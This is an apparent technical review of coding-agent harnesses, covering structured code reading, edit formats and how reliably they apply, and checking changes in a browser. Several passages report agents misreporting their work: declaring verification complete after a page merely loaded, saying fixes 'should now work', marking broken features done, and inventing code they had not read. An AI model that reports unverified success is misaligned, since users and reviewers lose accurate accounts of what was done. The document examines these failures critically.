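A window can cut a function in half. *CODESTRUCT* (Kim, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with two tools that work on named pieces of code. `readCode` lists the files in a folder. It returns the full text of a file under about 10,000 characters, and only an outline of the functions and classes in a longer one. Given a file and a name such as `User.load`, it returns that whole function. `editCode` inserts, replaces or removes a named piece, and rejects the change if the result contains a syntax error.

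Kim and colleagues compared these tools with SWE-agent's text tools on 500 SWE-bench tasks. The share of tasks GPT-5 solved rose from 66.0% to 67.2%, a six-task gain that could easily be chance, while its total cost fell from $574 to $462. The much weaker GPT-5-nano rose from 19.6% to 40.4%, as runs that ended without a valid change fell from 233 to 36. Its cost rose by 41% because it kept working on tasks it would otherwise have abandoned.

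They also removed each tool in turn:

| Tools | GPT-5-mini solved | GPT-5-mini cost | Qwen3-32B solved | Qwen3-32B cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text tools only | 60.4% | $150.97 | 14.8% | $55.64 |
| Both CodeStruct tools | 62.0% | $101.83 | 16.0% | $45.93 |
| Without `editCode` | 60.6% | $141.22 | 12.8% | $44.25 |
| Without `readCode` | 56.8% | $109.46 | 8.2% | $64.58 |

Removing the read tool reduced accuracy more than removing the edit tool did in both models. Removing the edit tool raised costs by 39% for GPT-5-mini but lowered them slightly for Qwen3-32B, so Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the edit tool mainly saves money rests on one model.

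Both models also did worse without `readCode` than with text tools alone, so the drop partly reflects a mismatched set of tools as well as the value of structured reading. Kim and colleagues attribute it to prompts that still expected structured navigation, although they report leaving the default prompts unchanged. Qwen3-32B solved 60 tasks with both tools that it failed without `readCode`. On those tasks, its text replacements rose from 314 to 2,456 when `readCode` was removed, and 45 of the runs ran out of context.

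The most striking CodeStruct example is a Django repair in which the agent located its target in 2 steps instead of 21. This is weak evidence because the printed trace shows an edit to a different part of Django from the bug described. CodeStruct also works on one file at a time, so it can't list a function's callers elsewhere in the project.

### What agents inspect and what they use

*ContextBench* measures whether agents gather the code that a repair needs. For 1,136 tasks in eight programming languages, experts started from the accepted fix and traced the other code someone would need to understand to write it. The harness logged every passage an agent opened. Before submitting a repair, the agent had to list the passages it had used. "Usage drop" measures how much of the relevant code an agent opened was missing from its final list. These results are for 500 of the tasks, with agents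 using only shell commands.

| Model | Needed lines covered | Gathered lines that were needed | Usage drop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.8% | 37.4% | 0.196 | 53.0% |
| GPT-5 | 60.6% | 30.1% | 0.179 | 47.2% |
| Devstral 2 | 40.4% | 48.5% | 0.435 | 40.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.3% | 52.9% | 0.431 | 36.4% |

The two models that left the most relevant code off their lists after opening it also solved the fewest tasks. But the measure relies on the agent's own list, so it also counts code as lost if the agent used it but forgot to list it. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem by splitting runs into search, read and edit stages, which separates agents that never found the code from those that found it and still failed.

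*ContextBench* also warns that irrelevant code can impair a model's reasoning, but it can't establish that by comparing four models that differ in many other ways. Zhang and colleagues ran a better test by varying what GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini each saw. According to The Decoder's *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines*, the repair rate jumped only once more than half of the necessary passages were visible, and extra code then did little harm. The effect was much smaller on harder tasks. An agent that is unsure whether a passage matters should usually read it, provided the cost is tolerable.

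### How a bad read shows up later

A search can lead the agent to the wrong copy of a file. Suppose the shop's build process generates `dist/checkout.js` from `src/checkout.js`. If the agent edits the generated copy, the harness will report that the edit succeeded and the page may even work, but the next build will overwrite the fix. The agent can prevent this by checking which file the build reads.

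An agent that changes a function but misses one of its callers can break another part of the program. If it adds a required argument to `orderTotal` and updates only the cart page, for example, the invoice page may break. Columbia DAPLab's *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026) reports more failures as the number of files grows, including agents forgetting to update some components. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) includes a task in which the agent receives one change and has to find the other files it affects. Lin and colleagues also found the reverse mistake, in which the agent stops at the call and never reaches the function that needs the repair.

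The model may also invent the code it didn't see. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, describes a SWE-bench task with a two-line fix. The shell returned only the beginning and end of a long file, with a warning that the middle was missing. Gemini 2.5 Pro continued as if it had read everything and invented a parent class called `BaseWriter`, a method for it and the method's code. It gave up after 39 turns and 693 modified lines. GPT-5 read the missing part and fixed the bug on its first attempt. Many harnesses block edits to files the agent hasn't read, and a transcript can show that an agent never opened a file it claimed to have read. Neither check would have caught this error, because Gemini had opened the file.

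## Editing a file or writing a new one

Once the agent knows what to change, it has to write the change in a form the harness can apply. An edit consists of new text and an anchor that marks where the text belongs. The anchor can be a copy of the old code, a line number or a label. If the anchor is wrong, the harness will either reject the edit or put correct code in the wrong place.

### Six edit formats

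| Format | Anchor | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Search and replace | An exact copy of the old text | Old text and new text |
| Unified diff | Line numbers and surrounding lines | Surrounding, removed and added lines |
| OpenAI's patch format | Surrounding lines only | Surrounding, removed and added lines |
| Line range | Line numbers | New text |
| Tagged lines | Line numbers with short codes | Tags and new text |
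| Whole file | None, only the file's path | The entire file |

Suppose the shop's agent wants the discounted total rounded to whole cents. It replaces line 15 of `src/pricing.js`, which reads `return subtotal;`, with three new lines. In search and replace, which Claude Code uses, the request looks like this (`\n` is a line break):

```json
{
  "path": "src/pricing.js",
  "old_string": "  return subtotal;",
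  "new_string": "  const discount = subtotal * rate;\n  const total = subtotal - discount;\n  return Math.round(total * 100) / 100;"
}
```

Here is the same change in OpenAI's patch format, which Codex uses:

```
*** Begin Patch
*** Update File: src/pricing.js
@@ export function orderTotal(items, code) {
   const subtotal = sumPrices(items);
   const rate = discountRate(code);
-  return subtotal;
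+  const discount = subtotal * rate;
+  const total = subtotal - discount;
+  return Math.round(total * 100) / 100;
 }
*** End Patch
```

In a patch, a minus sign marks a line to remove, a plus sign a line to add, and a space a line that stays. The model writes the patch as plain text. Codex also accepted a JSON-wrapped version until May 2026, according to *Codex CLI Deletes Function-Style apply_patch* (2026). In a unified diff, the format Git uses to display changes, the `@@` line would contain `-13,4 +13,6`, meaning four lines starting at line 13 become six. The model has to give those counts before it writes the lines.

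The security researcher Can Bölük designed a third approach, called hashline, and described it in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (2026). The read tool tags every line with its number and a short hash, a code computed from the line's content. The edit then refers to the tag. In simplified form:

```
What the agent reads:
14:b8|  const rate = discountRate(code);
15:e1|  return subtotal;

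What it writes:
replace 15:e1
  const discount = subtotal * rate;
  const total = subtotal - discount;
  return Math.round(total * 100) / 100;
```

The model doesn't have to copy any old code, and the harness can reject the edit if line 15 has changed. The check can miss a change, because with a two-digit hexadecimal hash, a changed line would keep its old tag by chance about one time in 256.

### How the harness applies an edit

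The details vary, but a careful harness handles a search-and-replace edit roughly as follows.

1. It checks that the file exists, that the agent may change it and that the agent has read it.
2. It checks whether the file has changed since the agent read it. If so, it rejects the edit and tells the agent to read the file again.
3. It looks for the old text. If the text occurs exactly once, the harness continues. If it occurs several times, the harness rejects the edit. If it doesn't occur at all, the harness returns an error or tries a looser match.
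4. It may show the change to the user and wait for approval. The file can change during that wait, as *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files* points out, so the harness needs to repeat the check in step 2.
5. It saves the new text and returns a result. OpenAI's *Apply Patch* specifies "completed" or "failed", with a short explanation of any failure.

A patch can cover several files, and one part may fail after others have succeeded. OpenAI leaves it to developers to decide whether to keep the successful parts or undo everything.

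Whitespace can make step 3 fail. If `pricing.js` indents with tabs and the model writes two spaces, the two versions look almost the same on screen, but an exact search finds nothing.

The old text may also occur more than once. If a second function in `pricing.js`, `invoiceTotal`, also ends with `return subtotal;`, the anchor in the example matches both. The agent can fix this by including the line above in the anchor. In *Copy-as-Decode* (2026), Liu automatically converted known-correct edits into search-and-replace edits. Depending on the dataset, only 81–94% of them reproduced the right file, and repeated anchors caused all the failures.

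Line numbers become outdated when an edit adds or removes lines above them. Suppose the agent reads `pricing.js`, adds a one-line import at the top and then replaces line 15, intending to change `return subtotal;`. The old line 14 is now line 15, so the harness overwrites `const rate = discountRate(code);` instead. The file is still valid JavaScript, but the function crashes because `rate` is no longer defined. The agent caused the shift by making two edits from a single read, and could have avoided the problem by making the lower edit first.

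The user or another program, such as a code formatter, can also change the file. The prompt OpenAI publishes in *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* tells the agent to stop and ask the user when it notices changes it didn't make, and never to revert the user's changes unless asked.

Agents that instruct the model to read a file before editing it don't always check that it has. For *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of eleven agents as of July 2026. The prompt for Mistral Vibe, a coding agent from the French company Mistral, forbids editing a file before reading it or in the same turn as the first read. OpenCode's tool description warns that an edit will fail if the agent hasn't read the file, but Barbaste and colleagues found no code that tracks reads.

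### Refused edits and misplaced edits

It is much worse for the harness to put an edit in the wrong place than to reject it, because the agent gets a success message and carries on. After a rejection, the agent has lost a call but can try again. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) measures how misplaced edits depend on the format.

Althoubi took 640 edits to 224 Python files and determined the correct result of each in advance. A program wrote the edits in several formats, then changed the files' indentation or added or removed lines above the target. This produced 23,040 trials. No model had to work out the change, so any difference in results came from the format and the way the program applied it.

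| Format | Correct, file unchanged | Correct, file disturbed | Misplaced, file disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and replace, exact | 100% | 17.6% | 0% |
| Search and replace, ignoring whitespace differences | 100% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Search and replace, accepting similar text | 100% | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff | 100% | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Line range | 100% | 0% | 99.1% |

Exact matching refused most edits to disturbed files but misplaced none. The dramatic figure for line ranges was almost inevitable, because an edit to line 15 will nearly always be wrong once its target has moved to line 16. The figure doesn't measure how often such shifts happen in real work. When edits replaced a whole function by name, 12.7% hit the wrong function even in unchanged files, because two functions had the same name. CodeStruct's longer names, such as `User.load`, would prevent some of these collisions.

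Exact search and replace misplaced 2.0% of edits when Althoubi let the program take the first of several matches instead of refusing. Accepting similar text became far riskier when one edit changed two places. It misplaced 39.3% of those edits because each place had a shorter anchor. It refused none of them, so it gave no warning of any error.

Althoubi's proposed remedy, Robust-Apply, is a stricter set of rules:

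- Refuse an anchor that is too short.
- Accept an exact match, or one that differs only in whitespace, if it is the only one.
- Otherwise, accept the most similar passage only if its similarity is at least 0.90 and it beats the second-best passage by at least 0.20.
- Refuse everything else.

For example, if the closest passages in `orderTotal` and `invoiceTotal` score 0.95 and 0.93, the harness rejects the edit because the margin is only 0.02. Robust-Apply misplaced one edit in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of single-place edits to disturbed files, compared with 98% for the method that accepted any sufficiently similar text. That seems a good trade for an agent, which can reread the file and try again. But Althoubi tested only nine edits from a real model, too few to show how often agents would face this choice.

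### Editing compared with rewriting the whole file

Say that the file has 400 lines of 40 characters, or about 10 tokens per line. Allow another 30 tokens for the path and the other fields. The three-line change then costs:

| Format | Lines of code written | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Hashline | 3 | 60 |
| Search and replace | 4 | 70 |
| OpenAI's patch format | 8 | 110 |
| Whole file | 402 | 4,050 |

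The rewrite is also slow. Liu measured about 24 milliseconds per token for a small model on a single processor. At that speed, the rewrite takes 97 seconds, compared with under two seconds for search and replace. The output also becomes input for every later call. A rewrite at call 3 of the twelve-call shop repair would add 36,450 input tokens over the remaining nine calls, before caching, while search and replace would add 630.

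The advantage of search and replace shrinks as the change grows. Replacing *k* lines with *k* new ones takes about 2*k* lines, because the model writes both versions. In a 400-line file, search and replace is therefore as long as a full rewrite when about 200 lines change, or fewer if the edit needs extra lines to make its search text unique. In *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained models on whichever was shorter for each example, the edit or the full code. Combined with edits that replace whole functions or blocks, this cut time and cost by over 30% on long files and kept accuracy about the same as with full rewrites.

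A model that rewrites a whole file can't get an anchor wrong, but it has to reproduce every unchanged line. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested how well 19 models do this. They gave the models a document and an instruction, such as splitting an accounting ledger into files by category, and then asked them to undo the change, which should restore the original. After ten round trips, the three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average.

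Python was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models returning the files essentially intact. The tasks also required restructuring whole documents, so the 25% figure overstates the risk of rewriting a file to fix three lines. Newer models may do better. For a web project, I expect the main danger to be in long pages of text, price lists and similar content, where a wrong word or number won't cause an error. Giving the models tools didn't help, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. But the models still tended to write whole files, so this isn't evidence against targeted edits.

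### Which formats models write well

Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues (2025) built *Diff-XYZ* from 1,000 real code changes, 200 in each of five programming languages. Models had to apply a given change, reverse it, or write the change when shown the old and new code. The last task is closest to an agent's, but the model doesn't have to work out what the new code should be. The table shows how often the written change reproduced the new code exactly.

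| Model | Unified diff | Unified diff without line numbers | Search and replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 69% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 78% | 69% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 30% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 50% | 44% | 7% |

Search and replace was clearly best for the larger models, but the smallest one could hardly use it. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that search and replace does well partly because the model doesn't have to predict line numbers. Their results give little support to this, since removing the numbers from unified diffs lowered all four scores. The test also ignored wrong line numbers wherever it could place the change without them. Familiarity with the format may matter more, since GPT-4.1, when not given a description of unified diff, often wrote OpenAI's patch format, which OpenAI had trained it to produce.

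Cheng and colleagues, who penalised wrong line numbers, trained the same model separately on each format and measured the share of coding tasks it solved. The model averaged 57.1% with full rewrites and 54.4% with diffs anchored by surrounding code, but only 37.7% with diffs that relied on line numbers, even when the numbers were printed beside the code.

Bölük's February 2026 comparison used complete agent runs. He introduced small bugs, such as a swapped operator or a missing early return, into files from React, a JavaScript library for building web interfaces. An agent received a description of the bug and tools to read, edit and write files. Sixteen models, despite the "15" in the title, attempted 180 tasks three times with each of three formats: OpenAI's patch format, search and replace, and hashline. A run succeeded if it restored the original file.

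The patch format came last for nearly every model, and hashline matched or beat search and replace for most. Grok Code Fast 1 scored 6.7% with patches and 68.3% with hashline, but that gap mostly reflects how badly it handled patches. Gemini 3 Flash scored 78.3% with hashline, only 5 points more than with the best alternative. Hashline also cut Grok 4 Fast's output tokens by 61%, because the model stopped retrying failed edits.

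The patch runs lacked the constrained output that Codex uses. OpenAI publishes a grammar for its patches, and software can use it to block any token that would make a patch malformed. This would have helped with badly formed patches, but not with patches whose surrounding lines didn't match the file. Bölük gives overall patch failure rates of 50.7% for Grok 4 and 46.2% for GLM-4.7 without separating the two causes, so it's unclear how much the grammar would have helped. The results are a good reason not to give OpenAI's format to models that haven't learned it, but they are weak evidence against using it in Codex. Hashline has since become a patch language with its own grammar, according to the project's *edit* page.

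The developer nwyin tried to replicate the hashline result in *Hashline vs Replace*, using three models and 20 tasks in each of three languages. Across the three models, search and replace succeeded in 50 of 60 Python attempts and hashline in 41. Both succeeded in 48 in TypeScript, and hashline led 47 to 45 in Rust. The hashline figures came from earlier runs, and each model tried each task only once, so even the Python gap is tentative. nwyin also suggests that Bölük's agents benefited from automatic error checks after each edit, which could have affected the comparison. The replication didn't include the patch format, so it didn't test the largest differences Bölük found.

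The model mattered more than the choice between these two formats. With search and replace, Gemini 3 Flash solved 54 of nwyin's 60 tasks and GPT-4.1-mini solved 37. Hashline is therefore reasonable for a model that struggles to copy text, but the evidence doesn't justify switching a strong model that already handles search and replace.

nwyin also examined 20 failed edits. In about 11, the model had invented the old text, and in about eight it had copied line numbers into it. Only one had a whitespace error. Looser matching never rescued an edit. This doesn't contradict Althoubi's results, because the files in nwyin's tests didn't change between reading and editing.

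### What current agents do

Ten of the eleven agents that Barbaste and colleagues studied edit code. They differ most in what they do when they can't find the exact text they're looking for in the file.

| Agent | Main format | If there is no exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, OpenHands, Mistral Vibe | Search and replace | Return an error |
| Pi | Search and replace | Ignores differences in whitespace and special characters, then returns an error |
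| Gemini CLI | Search and replace | Tries looser matches, then asks a model to repair the edit |
| Hermes | Search and replace, or patch | Tries looser matches, suggests the closest lines, and turns to a whole-file write after three failures |
| OpenCode | Patch for GPT models, search and replace for others | Tries looser matches |
| Aider | Thirteen formats, chosen by model | Tries similar text, then suggests similar lines |
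| Codex | Patch | Retries the part that failed |
| mini-SWE-agent | Shell commands | Returns the shell's error |

Bui's OpenDev tries eight looser matching methods in turn. One looks for a block with the right first and last lines, and when several blocks qualify, it requires the text in between to be only 0.3 similar on a scale from 0 to 1. Robust-Apply's threshold is 0.90, though the two scores aren't directly comparable because OpenDev has already matched the first and last lines. A threshold of 0.3 still looks risky, since many functions in a project end with the same brace and some begin alike.

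The popularity of loose matching isn't strong evidence that it works, because projects that use it have partly copied each other. In code comments, Hermes credits OpenCode for its method, and OpenCode credits Gemini CLI and another agent, Cline.

The old version of Mistral Vibe used similarity only to suggest the closest text in error messages, never to apply an edit. Barbaste and colleagues report this in a footnote, but it weakens their claim that the product abandoned loose matching for exact matching as models improved. They also call the editing strategy one of the most important influences on an agent's accuracy, but they compared source code and did not measure accuracy.

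Another approach is to have a separate model make the edits. In *SWE-Edit*, the main agent describes the change and a second agent, trained to choose between edit formats, carries it out. The system solved 2.1% more SWE-bench tasks at 17.9% lower cost. It also used a separate agent to read files, so some of the improvement may not come from the editor.

### Choosing a format and checking the saved file

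For most work, the evidence supports a few simple rules.

- Use the format that the model's developer trained it on. For OpenAI's coding models, that is the patch format. For most other large models, search and replace is the safest default.
- Copy whole lines into the anchor, and add neighbouring lines until the text occurs only once.
- Avoid bare line numbers unless the harness rejects edits to files that have changed.
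- After a refused edit, read that part of the file again before retrying. The model may have invented the old text, and a second guess is unlikely to be better.
- Rewrite the whole file only if it is short or if about half of it is changing.

An agent needs no anchor to write a new file, but it can overwrite an existing one by mistake. Mistral Vibe prevents this with a write tool that only creates files. The agent should also search for existing code before creating a file. If it creates `pricing_fixed.js` and leaves `pricing.js` unchanged, the shop will keep loading the old file. OpenHands's prompt forbids this kind of duplicate.

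A success message means only that the harness saved something. To check the saved file, the agent should first compare it with the previous version, for example with `git diff`. For the rounding change, the diff should show one line removed and three added, all inside `orderTotal`. This comparison is essential after a full rewrite, because any other removed line is probably one the model dropped by mistake.

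The agent should then read the complete function and run the project's syntax and code checks. The shifted edit described earlier would pass a syntax check, but a check for undefined names would catch the missing `rate`. The agent should then run a test that uses the changed lines. If the agent edited `invoiceTotal` instead, the SAVE10 test from the shop repair would fail, but a test suite that covered only shipping costs would still pass.

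## Checking the result in a browser

A clean diff and a passing test do not confirm that the page works. In the shop repair, the total was still $50.00 after the first edit passed a test, and the agent noticed only when it opened the cart and pressed the button.

Coding agents commonly use a browser through one of two tools. Playwright, Microsoft's software for controlling browsers from a program, has an MCP server that lets an agent open pages, click and type. Chrome DevTools for agents gives an agent Chrome's built-in inspection tools. It comes as an MCP server or a command-line program that uses fewer tokens, according to Google's *Streamline your AI coding workflow with Chrome DevTools for agents 1.0* (2026).

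### What the browser tools return

| Result | Playwright tool | Chrome DevTools tool | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree | `browser_snapshot` | `take_snapshot` | Text, labels, and which controls exist | Colours, overlaps, most drawn graphics |
| Screenshot | `browser_take_screenshot` | `take_screenshot` | Layout, colours, cut-off text | Anything off screen, and whether a control works |
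| Console messages | `browser_console_messages` | `list_console_messages` | Script errors and warnings | Wrong results that cause no error |
| Network requests | `browser_network_requests` | `list_network_requests` | Files and data the page requested, and failed requests | What the page did with the reply |
| Value read by a script | `browser_evaluate` | `evaluate_script` | One exact value, such as the total | Anything the script does not read |

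Agents usually start with the accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's elements, because it supplies the labels that later calls need. A Playwright snapshot of the shop's cart would include lines like these:

```
- heading "Your cart" [level=1] [ref=e4]
- text: "Total: $50.00"
- textbox "Discount code" [ref=e11]
- button "Apply" [ref=e12]
```

The agent passes `e12` to the click tool to press the button. These references can go out of date when the page changes, much as line numbers do after an edit. The harness in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) therefore attaches a fresh screenshot or page description to the result of every call that changes something.

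Different checks reveal different faults. If a cookie notice covers the "Apply" button, the accessibility tree still lists the button and the console is empty, but a screenshot shows the notice. If the server rejects the discount code, the screenshot shows only an unchanged total, while the list of network requests includes the failed one. If the page shows $45.00 but the shop stores the order at $50.00, the agent would find the fault only by opening the saved order.

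The five results also differ in how many tokens they use. Anthropic's rule of thumb for images is one token per 750 pixels, so a screenshot of 1,280 by 800 pixels uses about 1,365 tokens, however much is on the page. An accessibility tree uses the same number at about 109 lines, assuming 50 characters per line and four characters per token. The cart would need far fewer lines, but a catalogue of 200 products with four lines each would take 10,000 tokens. A script that returns only the total uses a few tokens for the result, plus those in the script itself.

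The number of calls can matter more than the size of each result. Suppose the agent tests four discount codes after the shop repair, when its prompt has reached 21,500 tokens. For each code, it opens the page, reads it, types the code, presses the button and reads the page again. If each call adds 1,500 tokens, the model processes 715,000 input tokens over those 20 calls, before caching. With one script per code to perform all five steps, it would make four calls and process 95,000. Google's *How P2ER built a high-trust environment for agentic coding* (2026) describes a digital agency, P2ER, that uses scripts in this way for logins and long, repetitive sequences.

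A script can also miss a problem that a user would run into. If it calls a button's click function directly, the button will respond even when a cookie notice covers it. Playwright's ordinary click first waits until the button is visible and nothing blocks it. It makes sense to set up a check with scripts but use an ordinary click for the action the user complained about.

### A procedure for checking a change

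For the discount code, a reasonable check goes like this:

1. Run the quick checks first. Syntax checks and unit tests take seconds, and there is little point in opening a page whose code doesn't compile.
2. Write down the expected result before looking at the page. Here, a $50.00 cart should become $45.00 after a customer enters SAVE10 and presses "Apply".
3. Start the server from the folder that contains the edits, using the project's own start command, and note the address it prints.
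4. Open that address, reload the page and confirm that the browser has received the new code.
5. Do what the customer would do, using the page's own controls.
6. Compare the total with the expected result. Read the console and look for failed network requests even if the total is right.
7. Try other states that the change could affect, then repeat the main action in a phone-sized window.
8. If something is wrong, repair the code and start again from step 1. Include the checks that passed earlier, because the repair may have broken them.

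Step 2 prevents a common kind of empty check. *How to Make Your Coding Agent Check Its Work in the Browser* (Ogbemudia, 2026) describes agents that opened a page, saw it load and reported that verification was complete. The shop's page also loaded before the repair, so this check would not show whether the repair worked. Ogbemudia also found that agents tend to announce that a fix "should now work" instead of opening the page again (step 8).

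The diff helps the agent choose which other states to check in step 7. In Ogbemudia's example, an agent changes shared code for drawing map layers. By tracing where that code runs, the agent can see that it should test the map's first appearance as well as selecting, filtering and resetting. In the shop, `orderTotal` also supplies the total on the invoice page, so the agent should open an invoice too.

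The agent doesn't need to test every combination. Three codes (valid, expired and misspelt), two kinds of customer (logged in and not) and two screen sizes make twelve combinations. Screen size is unlikely to change the total, so the agent could use scripts to check the total for the six combinations of code and customer, then inspect one screenshot at each size. Chrome DevTools for agents can resize the window, slow down the network and simulate a location. Google's *Chrome DevTools for agents* suggests asking an agent to simulate being in Berlin and check that a shop finder lists the local branch.

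### How a check can mislead

Suppose the owner left an old copy of the shop running on port 3000, the numbered address where many development servers run by default. The agent starts its own copy, which moves to port 3001 because 3000 is taken. If the agent then opens port 3000, it will see the old fault and may start trying to fix code that already works. It would be worse if the old copy worked, because it could hide a fault in the agent's version. P2ER gives each agent its own port and its own copies of the files and database, and its rules forbid tests that assume the default port.

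The browser can also run old code even when the page comes from the right server. It may have saved `checkout.js` before the repair and use that copy after a reload. The agent can guard against this by turning off the browser's cache. It can also read the script the page loaded and check that it contains the new field name, `discount-code`.

An existing login can also make a check misleading. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with Chrome*, Claude Code opens tabs in the user's own Chrome and shares its logins. Chrome DevTools for agents normally starts a separate browser, but it can also connect to one that is already open. Sharing a session lets the agent reach pages behind a login, but the result then depends on that user's permissions, saved cart and earlier actions. An expired code might work in the shop owner's account but not in a customer's, or SAVE10 might already be applied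 to the saved cart. A fresh browser profile with an ordinary customer account is a better test. It also gives the agent less access to misuse if a page contains hidden instructions.

A single screenshot can make a broken page look finished. A picture of the cart at $45.00 on a wide screen doesn't show whether the field fits on a phone, or whether the discount still applies on the payment page. Ogbemudia saw "save" buttons that appeared to work until someone refreshed the page. In *Beyond NL2Code*, a survey of research on generating code from images, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) similarly concluded that a page can match its design closely and still have buttons that do nothing. They recommend combining several kinds of evidence and testing several states.

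In *Let your AI agent capture its changes with the Playwright CLI*, the developer Tim Deschryver (2026) describes how the agent on his project records its whole sequence of actions and takes screenshots of the important states. The agent inspects them, then attaches them to the proposed code change for a person to review. This is more useful than one final screenshot because the reviewer can see what the agent did to get there, though the recording covers only the path the agent chose.

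The test data can hide faults as well. P2ER found that invented data often concealed problems in the connections between systems, so its agents test with real hotel prices, which change with the season. A fixed expected total would soon be wrong, so the tests have to check a rule instead, such as "the total falls by 10%".

### What browser feedback adds

*Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes how Claude built a web application over many sessions. Without explicit instructions, Claude would change the code, perhaps run unit tests or send the server a request from the shell, and mark a feature complete even though it didn't work from start to finish. It had skipped end-to-end testing, which means going through a whole user task on the running program. Claude mostly tested features properly once the prompt told it to use a browser as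 a person would. Anthropic reports a dramatic improvement but gives no figures. Claude couldn't see the browser's built-in alert boxes through the browser tool, and features that used them tended to have more bugs.

The developer Marco Molinari set up a more direct comparison in October 2026, described in Tag1's *Code Is the Bridge*. Two Claude Code sessions used the same model and the same prompt to build a copy of the arcade game Breakout, but only one had a browser. Adding the browser took one extra paragraph of instructions and one extra software package. Breakout suits the comparison because it is hard to tell from code alone whether a ball bounces convincingly. Molinari ran each setup only once, so any difference between the two games could be chance.

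Larger experiments have used WebGen-Bench, a set of 101 website requests with 647 tests. An agent performs each test in a browser, and a partial success counts as half a success. Three systems improved their scores, but their baselines differ so much that the gains aren't comparable.

#### WebGen-Agent

WebGen-Agent, from Lu, Ren and colleagues (2025), builds a site in up to 20 steps. At each step, a coding model edits the files and the harness tries to start the site. If that works, a second model looks at a screenshot of the home page, scores it and suggests improvements. Once the page looks acceptable, a browser agent tests the site's features and the system scores the result. After five failed steps in a row, the system returns to the best earlier version, and at the end it keeps the best version.

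With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the system scored 51.9%, compared with 26.4% for Bolt.diy, an open-source website builder, using the same model. That looks like strong evidence for browser feedback, but most of the gain probably came from elsewhere. Lu and colleagues also added the parts one at a time, using DeepSeek-V3:

| Version | Tests passed | Appearance (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Bolt.diy | 20.8% | 2.0 |
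| WebGen-Agent, error messages only | 45.9% | 3.0 |
| With screenshots | 46.6% | 3.6 |
| With screenshots and browser testing | 49.9% | 3.4 |
| Also returns to earlier versions | 51.2% | 3.7 |
| Also keeps the best version | 52.6% | 3.8 |

WebGen-Agent was 25.1 points ahead of Bolt.diy before it received any browser feedback. Screenshots and browser testing together added 4.0 points, and returning to or keeping better versions added 2.7. Screenshots mainly improved the site's appearance, and browser testing improved its functions more than screenshots did.

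Extra computation could explain part of the 4.0 points, because each kind of feedback brought more model calls and more chances to edit. Qwen2.5-VL-32B both supplied the feedback and judged the final tests, so the agent may have learned to satisfy that particular judge. This probably had little effect, since the score barely changed when GPT-4o supplied the feedback instead (52.1%).

#### VF-Coder

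*Coding with Eyes* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes VF-Coder, a system that splits the work among three agents. One plans, one operates the program by looking at screenshots, and one repairs the code. VF-Coder raised the WebGen-Bench score from 31.8% to 41.8%, with Gemini 3 Flash as the model throughout.

The baseline was again Bolt.diy, but VF-Coder repaired Bolt.diy's finished sites instead of building its own. The 10-point gain is therefore the difference between the same sites before and after additional work, and the extra computation could explain much of it. A fairer baseline would have given another agent the same budget to repair the sites without viewing them in a browser. The share of tests that failed because the site wouldn't start was 14.7% both before and after the repairs, so the improvement seems to have come from sites that already ran.

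Liu and colleagues did run a text-only version on a different task, building 984 desktop programs from screenshots:

| Version | Programs that passed every check | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no repair | 21.7% | $0.015 |
| Repair using text only | 24.8% | $0.135 |
| Visual testing, text-only repair | 27.6% | $0.196 |
| Visual testing and repair | 28.3% | $0.206 |

Nearly half of the 6.6-point gain came from repair without screenshots. The visual version gained another 3.5 points but cost 53% more than text-only repair, so even here the budgets weren't equal. Seeing the program helped mostly with finding faults. Once the operator had described a fault, also giving the repair agent the picture added only 0.7 points. These results call for some caution because two detailed scores in the third row are identical to those reported for Cursor's agent elsewhere in the paper, which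 looks like a copying error.

#### TDDev

TDDev applies test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests before the code. A testing agent reads the page's accessibility tree, writes one Playwright action at a time and decides whether the feature works. If it doesn't, the coding agent gets a report of what the tester did, where the test failed and what was on the page.

In *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications*, Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tried this in three ways on 20 WebGen-Bench applications. The incremental version builds one feature at a time, with up to five attempts at each. The whole-project version builds everything first, then goes through up to five rounds of testing and repair. The agentic version gives the coding agent the testing tools and lets it decide when to use them. The baseline agent received the text of the tests but had no testing tools and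 only one attempt. All the results below come from a deliberately simple coding agent.

| Coding model and tester | Baseline | Incremental | Whole-project | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, testing its own work | 67.8% | 84.6% | 83.2% | 91.5% |
| MiniMax M3, testing its own work | 65.1% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3.5, testing its own work | 75.0% | 79.8% | 70.6% | 74.2% |
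| Qwen3.5, with Sonnet as tester | 75.0% | 84.4% | 81.8% | 84.4% |

Sonnet and MiniMax made large gains of 15.5 to 23.7 points. Gains were similar with OpenCode, a more capable coding agent, with MiniMax's score rising from 72.0% to about 89% in all three versions. But the agents repaired their work using the same human-written tests that later determined their scores. The results therefore show how well an agent can meet written requirements it can test, but are weaker evidence of how well it can meet needs that nobody wrote down.

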